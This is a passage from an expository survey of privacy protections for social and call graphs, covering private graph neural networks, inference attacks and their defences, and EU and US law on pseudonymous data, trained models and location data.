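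Researchers disagree about whether edge-level privacy is enough. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (2023) suggests that it might be, because edge-level noise also worked against membership attacks, which try to detect who was in the training data. Sajadmanesh and colleagues say that it fails whenever people's profiles are private too. Their argument is better, because a defence that stops one attack may not stop another. The same caution applies to their own test, in which node-level training with an ε of 16 reduced the AUC of a membership attack on Facebook data from 0.82 to 0.53. That is close to guessing, but it is an average, so a few people could still be exposed.

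### Does the graph still help?

A developer could avoid the problem by ignoring ties and using only people's own data. A private GNN is therefore worthwhile only if it is more accurate than such a model. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the right answer. Scores from different studies are not comparable because the researchers prepared the data differently.

| Method and privacy unit | ε | Data | Private GNN | GNN without privacy | No ties, without privacy | No ties, private |
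|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daigavane and colleagues, node | 12 | Research papers | 61.8% | 67.8% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Daigavane and colleagues, node | 12 | Reddit posts | 92.4% | 94.1% | 72.4% | 69.5% |
| GAP, edge | 4 | Facebook users | 76.3% | 83.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| GAP, node | 8 | Facebook users | 63.2% | 83.2% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| Saha and colleagues, node | 2 | Reddit posts | 76.7% | 94.8% | 69.5% | 59.9% |
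| Saha and colleagues, node | 2 | Facebook users at several colleges | 37.6% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 33.3% |

The private GNN beats the private model without ties in every row, but the result for several colleges is weak. The GNN leads there by 4.3 percentage points, while its score varied by about 7 points between training runs. A second design varied much less but led by only 1.3 points.

The formal guarantees also differ greatly. An ε of 12 allows one node to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 163,000, compared with 7.4 for an ε of 2. When Saha and colleagues tested Daigavane and colleagues' method on research papers with an ε of 8, it scored 43.2%, below the 48.6% of a private model that didn't use ties. This comparison may be too harsh, because Saha and colleagues used batches of at most 1,024 examples. Daigavane and colleagues had found that their method needs large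 batches, as it scored 53.5% with batches of 2,500 and 62.3% with 10,000.

The Reddit results provide little evidence about protecting people. Each node is a post, and two posts are linked if the same user commented on both. Node-level privacy therefore hides only one post, but a user who commented on 20 posts accounts for all 190 links among them.

In GAP's Facebook test, the model predicted students' class year partly from their friends. This is attribute inference, which private training does not prevent.

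### Learning from the ties themselves

A friend-recommendation model treats ties as training examples. It learns to give real ties higher scores than invented ones between random people. Ana appears in one example for each of her ties, and in any invented ties that include her.

*Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits Ana's influence in three ways. The method randomly removes ties until nobody has more than five. It chooses people for the invented ties so that nobody is drawn twice in the same batch. Finally, it clips more strictly when someone appears often, so if Ana is in four examples in a batch, each can count only a quarter as much. Ordinary clipping would let all four count fully and would need more noise to hide her.

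They used this method to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on new data. The models learned from one network which texts are linked, then predicted links in another. The table shows how often the models ranked the true link first. The column without fine-tuning shows the results with no training on links.

| Language model and test network | No fine-tuning | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 10 | Without privacy |
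|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, American research papers | 4.4% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 28.1% |
| Llama 2, clothing bought together | 19.5% | 32.7% | 34.8% | 41.0% |

Private fine-tuning kept between 45% and 71% of the improvement. But each protected entity was a paper or a product, so the guarantee for someone who had written ten papers would be much weaker than the stated ε.

The way a developer caps the number of ties can also undermine the privacy guarantee. In the earlier node-level privacy example, one newcomer to a chain of phone customers changed which ties the program kept all along the chain. In *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, Bobocea and Smith (2026) point out that if a program caps ties this way before private training starts, the training protects the content of someone's messages but not necessarily the list of people they write to. The capping step used by Huang and colleagues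 would need its own proof that it protects this list.

Bobocea and Smith instead use a stable capping method on every number in the gradient at every step. On two tasks, classifying Reddit comments and predicting votes on Wikipedia administrators from the accompanying comments, their models were about as accurate as those with the weaker guarantee. But training a model with 27,000 weights on 50,000 ties took about five hours instead of nine minutes. The version of Llama 2 that Huang and colleagues used has about seven billion weights, so this method is not yet practical for large models.

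Full node-level privacy also limits what a model can learn. Bobocea and Smith note that a model trained this way can't reliably predict ties from people's identities alone, because it would have to memorize who knows whom. It can still learn general patterns, such as that people with many mutual friends often know each other.

### Bayesian membership privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can change an attacker's beliefs, but not how certain the attacker ends up. This matters for graphs because the way a developer chooses the training nodes can already reveal who is probably included. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, propose limiting the attacker's final certainty directly. For every node and every possible output, they require

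e^(−ε_L) ≤ P(in the training data | output) / P(not in the training data | output) ≤ e^(ε_R)

If ε_R is 1, the odds that someone is in the training data cannot exceed 2.7 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 73% sure. A separate parameter, ε_L, limits how sure the attacker can be that someone is absent. A developer can ignore ε_L if only membership is sensitive, as with a model trained on users whom a platform considers vulnerable.

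Suppose an attacker knows that Ana is well connected and is therefore already 90% sure that she is in the training data. Under differential privacy with an ε of 1, the model could raise this to 96%. Under the Bayesian definition, ε_R has to be at least 2.2 for this data, even if the developer releases only random noise, because the odds are 9 to 1 before anyone sees the model. The Bayesian definition counts leakage from the choice of training nodes. An auditor testing for differential privacy can mistake this for leakage from the model.

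The guarantee is narrower in other ways. It assumes the attacker already knows the whole graph, everyone's attributes and labels, and how the developer chose the training nodes, but not which nodes were chosen, so it does not hide ties or attributes. It also depends on the stated probabilities, and may fail if the attacker has learned from another source who else was included. Differential privacy, by contrast, holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's records.

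So far the proposal is a way to measure leakage, and nobody has designed a training method that provably limits leakage by that measure. Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 models on random quarters of the citation network Cora and estimated ε_R by attacking them. The estimate for a graph convolutional network was 5.4, which corresponds to odds of 221 to 1, though a better attack could give a higher number.

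### Restricting outputs, spreading the data and deleting records

Other measures are cheaper than private training, but each stops only some attacks.

Returning fewer details gives an attacker less to compare, but it did little against link inference in tests by He, Jia and colleagues. Returning only the predicted label is not a complete defence either, since Yıldırım and Khosla cite a membership attack that needs only that label. Adding noise to the model's last layer helped more in their own tests, lowering the estimate from 5.4 to 3.2, which still allows odds of about 25 to 1.

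When edges are withheld at query time, the model makes each prediction from one person's own data. This blocks attacks that change Dev's data and watch for changes in Ema's prediction, because Dev's data no longer affects it. But predictions become less accurate, and the weights still contain what the model learned from the edges. The effect on membership inference is unpredictable. In the tests on Cora, withholding edges lowered the estimated ε_R of one type of network from 8.3 to 3.5 but raised the graph convolutional network's from 5.4 to 8.1.

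In federated training, several companies or phones train a shared model without pooling their data. Each sends only the updates it calculates from its own records. This protects people if someone breaks into the central server, but the updates and the finished model can still leak information. Graphs are harder to handle this way because ties cross the boundaries between datasets. If one company holds people's profiles and another holds their ties, they have to exchange information about neighbours, which can reveal the ties. Daigavane and colleagues note that some federated methods add noise only to this exchange, which does not protect a person's whole neighbourhood. Sajadmanesh and colleagues describe another design in which the server already knows all the ties.

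Unlearning is meant to remove a person's data and its influence from a trained model. The reliable way is to retrain without that data, which takes a lot of computation if people leave every day. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but on a graph they also have to correct for everyone whose calculations included the deleted person, up to 110 others in the example with ten links and two rounds. Successful unlearning protects against membership attacks on the new model, but anyone who kept the old model can still attack that one, and could compare the two to work out who left. Deleting a single tie protects even less, because the remaining ties may be enough to predict it.

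### Decisions before training a friend-recommendation model

Suppose a social network wants to train a model that suggests new contacts.

The team should first check whether the model needs ties at all and, if so, which ones. It can compare the planned model with one that uses only what people have chosen to show, such as their school or employer, and with a simple count of mutual friends. Mutual friends will probably improve the suggestions a lot. Uploaded address books and shared locations need a stronger justification, because they contain information about people who may never have given it to the company. A model trained on locations might suggest two patients of the same addiction clinic to each other.

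The privacy unit should match the harm. Edge-level privacy may be enough if profiles are public and the danger is that someone discovers one hidden friendship. It would not have been enough for the performer whose private account Facebook recommended to her fans, because she needed to hide the connection between two whole accounts. For her, the unit should be a person with all their accounts, because node-level privacy protects each account separately and so gives a weaker guarantee to someone who has two.

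Private training would not have prevented that recommendation either. A model that has learned only general patterns can still expose people when it is applied to the current graph. In the six-person graph, Farid's only contact is Ema, so if the network suggests Dev to him because of a mutual friend, Farid can conclude that Ema knows Dev. The team also needs rules for suggestions, such as requiring several mutual friends, using only ties that the recipient is allowed to see, and letting people opt out of being suggested. Adding noise to the neighbours' totals, as GAP does, could also help, but it would worsen suggestions most for people with few friends.

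Access to the model determines which attacks are realistic. Ordinary users see only a short list of names, but they can influence the list by opening new accounts and choosing their contacts. The team can restrict exact scores and embeddings to the few employees who need them, limit the number of queries, and prevent outsiders from changing one person's data and observing the effect on others.

Finally, the team should decide in advance what test result would stop the launch. A low average AUC is poor evidence of safety. A better test compares an attacker who can use the model with one who has only public profiles and visible ties. Suppose the attacker without the model is right on 60 of their 100 most confident guesses about hidden ties. The model adds little if the attacker using it gets 62 right, but it leaks if that attacker gets 90. The test should use a realistic share of linked pairs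 instead of half, and report results separately for people with few ties or private accounts. It should also include attackers who know about the defences and who use the model's suggestions, which are all that most outsiders will see. A failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail, so the team should also state the ε and privacy unit of the training, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the data or the rules for suggestions.

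## When does the law treat this data, or a model trained on it, as personal?

Under European law, a pseudonymous call graph or phone trace is personal data if someone could identify the people in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The data therefore stays personal for a phone company that keeps the key linking codes to customers. For a recipient without the key, its status depends on what else the recipient can find out, but detailed graphs and traces will seldom count as anonymous. European regulators apply a similar test to trained models. In the United States, protection depends more on who holds the data and who wants it.

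### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its definition lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Under Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if the data's holder or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling them out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no such means would identify anyone, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

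The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), turned this test into three questions in its Opinion 05/2014. The table applies them to the files of Ana's phone company.

| Question | Call graph with codes | Phone trace with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone single out one person's records? | Only Ana has three ties | Four places and times are usually enough |
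| Can someone link records about the same person? | All of a person's calls share a code, and habits can link old codes to new ones | Home and workplace can link the trace to a directory |
| Can someone infer a fact about a person? | Ben has called the debt-advice line, even if nobody can tell his node from Chloe's | Ana was at the hospital on Thursday |

Both files fail on every question. The Working Party asked publishers to assess the risk of identification in full when a file fails any question, so one failure does not settle the file's status. But it said that travel records, for example, stay personal even without names, as long as anyone still has the originals. It counted broad statistics as anonymous, such as a route having 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays.

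The third question is too broad if taken literally. The Working Party defined inference as deducing an attribute with significant probability, so even the survey rates in Ema's example would fail. The question works better if it covers only what a file reveals about the particular people it describes.

In 2021, the EDPB applied the test to a social graph. WhatsApp had derived codes from the phone numbers of non-users in its users' address books, and argued that the codes were anonymous because each could stand for several numbers. The EDPB disagreed, partly because WhatsApp stored each code together with the users whose address books contained the number. Such connections form a pattern that becomes more distinctive as the network grows. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

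### A recipient who cannot identify anyone

Suppose the phone company gives the coded call graph to a university but keeps the names to itself. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the long-disputed question of whether a recipient like the university holds personal data.

In 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, intervened at the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code that only the Board could match to a name. Several people complained that the Board had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but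 a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal for everyone. The comments remained personal for the Board, which had the names. They might not be personal for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protection nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as cross-checking with other data. The judges did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. They found that the Board should have told people about Deloitte either way, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on what the collector can identify. They set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

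A call graph would meet the second condition much less easily. The Board gave each comment its own code and removed duplicates, so Deloitte could not use the codes to gather one person's comments. A call graph keeps each person's records together, which the attacks on LiveJournal and Flickr required.

Passing the data on can also change whether it counts as personal. The Court relied on an earlier ruling about vehicle identification numbers, under which data made available to someone who can identify the people in it is personal for that recipient and indirectly for the holder too. If some readers could identify people in a published graph, the university publishing it would therefore have to treat publication as a disclosure of personal data, even if the university could not identify anyone itself.

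*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) notes that the Court considered only the intended recipient, not, for example, a hacker who breaks into the recipient's systems. It recommends adding the "motivated intruder" test used by Britain's privacy regulator, which asks whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify someone. It also warns against a formal reading of the law that plays down singling out when a company acts on individuals, as advertisers can without knowing their names.

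### Should the answer depend on who holds the data?

The EDPS had argued for an absolute test, under which pseudonymised data is personal for everyone as long as someone has the key. The recital refers to identification by the holder or "another person" and does not limit who that person can be. The EDPB supported the EDPS in court. It warned that under a relative test, where the answer depends on who holds the data, organisations could remove data from the law's scope by passing it to someone without the key, who could then publish it or send it abroad without restriction.

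The Court replied that if the existence of a key were always enough to make data personal, there would be no reason to weigh cost, time and technology. Some legal duties also make no sense for a holder who cannot identify anyone. Deloitte, for example, could hardly notify people whose names it did not have. The rule on onward sharing addresses much of the EDPB's concern. *Simplification that Delivers* (Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2026) also argues that an overly broad definition of personal data diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to people.

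The relative test describes the risk better but is harder to enforce. A regulator applying an absolute test only has to show that a key exists, while a relative test requires it to show what each recipient could find out. Recipients also have little reason to look hard for ways to identify people. For detailed graphs and traces, the two tests should usually lead to the same result, because much of the information needed to identify people is available to anyone online.

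### What cheaper identification changes

Under the Court's case law, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, because the law prohibits the identification or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The second reason is weaker now that AI agents can name some people from their home and work locations for about $5 each.

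The recital also refers to the technology available at the time of processing, and storing data counts as processing. An unchanged file that was anonymous in 2007 may therefore be personal now. This does not make every trace personal, since the agents still failed to name many people.

The first reason, legal prohibition, could defeat the purpose of the test if judges read it broadly. The GDPR forbids most identification without a legal basis, so nearly every pseudonymous file would count as anonymous on that ground alone. A prohibition is also poor evidence that a thief or a stalker will not try to identify people.

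### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a relative test into the GDPR as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its draft, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not alone make the information personal for that organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's rule on onward sharing. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which the EDPS said was inconsistent with the case law.

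The EU's governments rejected it too. White reports that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It also includes new wording on when someone is identifiable, so the practical result could still change, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl reports that the governments would let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

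None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once it has agreed on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

### When a model counts as anonymous

A model can be personal data too. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators should again consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

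The EDPB does not regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people whose data trained it. A friend-recommendation model that stores an embedding for each member and uses it to suggest that member to others probably belongs in this category. A fraud detector or a generator of artificial mobility traces could count as anonymous, but its developer would need evidence that it is.

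The EDPB expects developers to document how they selected and reduced the training data, which protections they used in training (such as differential privacy), and how the model withstood attacks. The attacks it lists include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of training data. A model open to the public may need stronger evidence than one that only employees can use.

For a model trained on ties, the tests should include link inference. They should also cover the ways the model will receive links in use, because how it received them affected leakage in Khosla's experiments. A developer who relies on differential privacy should give the regulator both ε and the privacy unit.

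The opinion gives no number for an acceptable risk, so it is unclear how a regulator should treat a model that leaks only a little on average.

The EDPB's test also leaves out people whose data was not used in training. A model could pass the test and still predict the politics of someone who never joined the network, if a user supplied a list of that person's friends. The prediction would itself be personal data, so the GDPR could restrict whoever made it.

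Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. If a model is not anonymous, they need a legal basis to keep and distribute it, and a regulator can order them to delete unlawfully used data or even the model. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law in training it. The developer can still face penalties for the training.

### Police access in the United States

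The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Older Supreme Court decisions held that people generally lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend that rule to a robbery suspect's cell-tower records. The FBI had no warrant when it obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant.

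The next case involved much less data per person but many more people. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. The police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied locations, labelled with codes instead of names, for 19 accounts that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. The police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of those accounts and the names of three account holders, including Okello Chatrie.

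In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that a geofence warrant is a search. The vote was six to three (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", even if they have turned on Google's location history. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the few hours of data in this case with the days or months in *Carpenter*.

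The Court asked the lower court to decide whether this geofence warrant was reasonable, given that it also covered people who happened to be nearby. It did not ban geofence warrants in general. Both rulings restrict the government, not companies, and neither case involved data that police had bought from a broker.

### Fines, orders and state bans

American phone companies have a legal duty to protect their customers' location data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that AT&T and Verizon had sold access to this data through intermediaries without making sure customers had agreed. It fined AT&T roughly $57 million and Verizon roughly $47 million, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Both companies paid and then went to court, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial first.

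The Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) explains that the Court regarded the FCC's orders as statements of the agency's views, and companies do not have to pay the fines right away. If a company refuses to pay, the government has to sue, and the company can then have a jury trial. The FCC can still issue fines, but they are a less immediate threat. The ruling was about procedure and did not address how carefully a carrier must guard location data.

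Apps and brokers fall under different rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices against several of them, including X-Mode and InMarket in January 2024, and Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics that December. Each order binds only the company it names. The Mobilewalla order bars the company from selling data about sensitive places, such as clinics and churches, or data that reveals where a person lives, and from keeping data from advertising auctions for purposes other than those auctions.

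The FTC does not consider data anonymous just because it uses codes instead of names. In 2024, its staff warned again that companies can still track people with hashed identifiers. Its orders against data brokers cover precise locations tied to a phone's advertising identifier, even if no name is attached.

Some states go further and ban the sale of precise location data even if the person agrees. Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026. Both define a location as precise if it places someone within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres). A circle of that radius covers 0.9 square kilometres, close to the precision of the phone data that Farzanehfar and colleagues used. A broker could therefore blur every position just enough to avoid the ban and still sell traces that are almost all unique. Limiting the number of points per person, or how long each person's code stays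 the same, would address this better than a radius alone.

Neither state treats a list of someone's contacts as sensitive data in its own right, although such a list can also reveal a person's religion or sexuality.

### One edge, two people

Most privacy laws give individuals rights over data about themselves, but the tie between Ana and Dev is data about both. EU law recognises that data can be about more than one person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. The court did not have to decide what happens when the two people disagree about what should be done with the data.

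Suppose Ana asks the phone company for a copy of her call log, and Dev wants nobody to know that they talk. The GDPR gives Ana a right to her data, but the copy must not harm the rights of others. Removing Dev's number might not hide him, because someone could recognise him from the call times, but removing the calls altogether would deny Ana part of her own history. In their guidance on moving data between services, EU regulators proposed a compromise in which phone records should include the other people's details, but the new service must not use them for its own purposes.

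Deletion is harder, because a company cannot delete an edge for only one person. If it hides the edge on Dev's page but leaves it on Ana's, anyone who sees Ana's page will still learn about it. How much say each person should have may depend on how the edge arose. Both people must confirm a Facebook friendship, but one person can decide to follow another on Twitter. If an analyst links Ana and Dev because their phones were near the same tower every Tuesday evening, neither chose to create the edge, and they may not know it exists.

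Regulators have rejected the idea that one person can consent for another. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined the social network Twoo €50,000 for using members' address books to send invitations to people who had not consented. The authority accepted that a site may briefly compare an address book with its list of members, provided it immediately deletes the data of everyone who isn't a member.

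Pseudonymous data also makes it hard to grant rights of access safely. If an organisation cannot tell which record belongs to whom, the GDPR excuses it from most individual requests unless the person provides information that identifies their record. Ana could do so by naming four places and times from her week. But an abusive partner who knew the same four points could make the same request and receive the rest of her trace. Checking a passport would not help, since the file contains no names to compare it with.

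Requiring consent from the people at both ends of an edge would protect each from the other's choices, but it would remove much of the graph. If 70% of people agreed, independently of their friends, only 49% of edges would have consent from both ends, and only 34% of triangles would have it from all three people. The loss would also be uneven, because privacy-conscious groups would largely disappear from the data. The GDPR allows some uses without consent if the organisation's interests outweigh those of the people affected. For a graph, that assessment has to include the people at both ends of every edge, and an objection from either should count even if the other is happy with the use.
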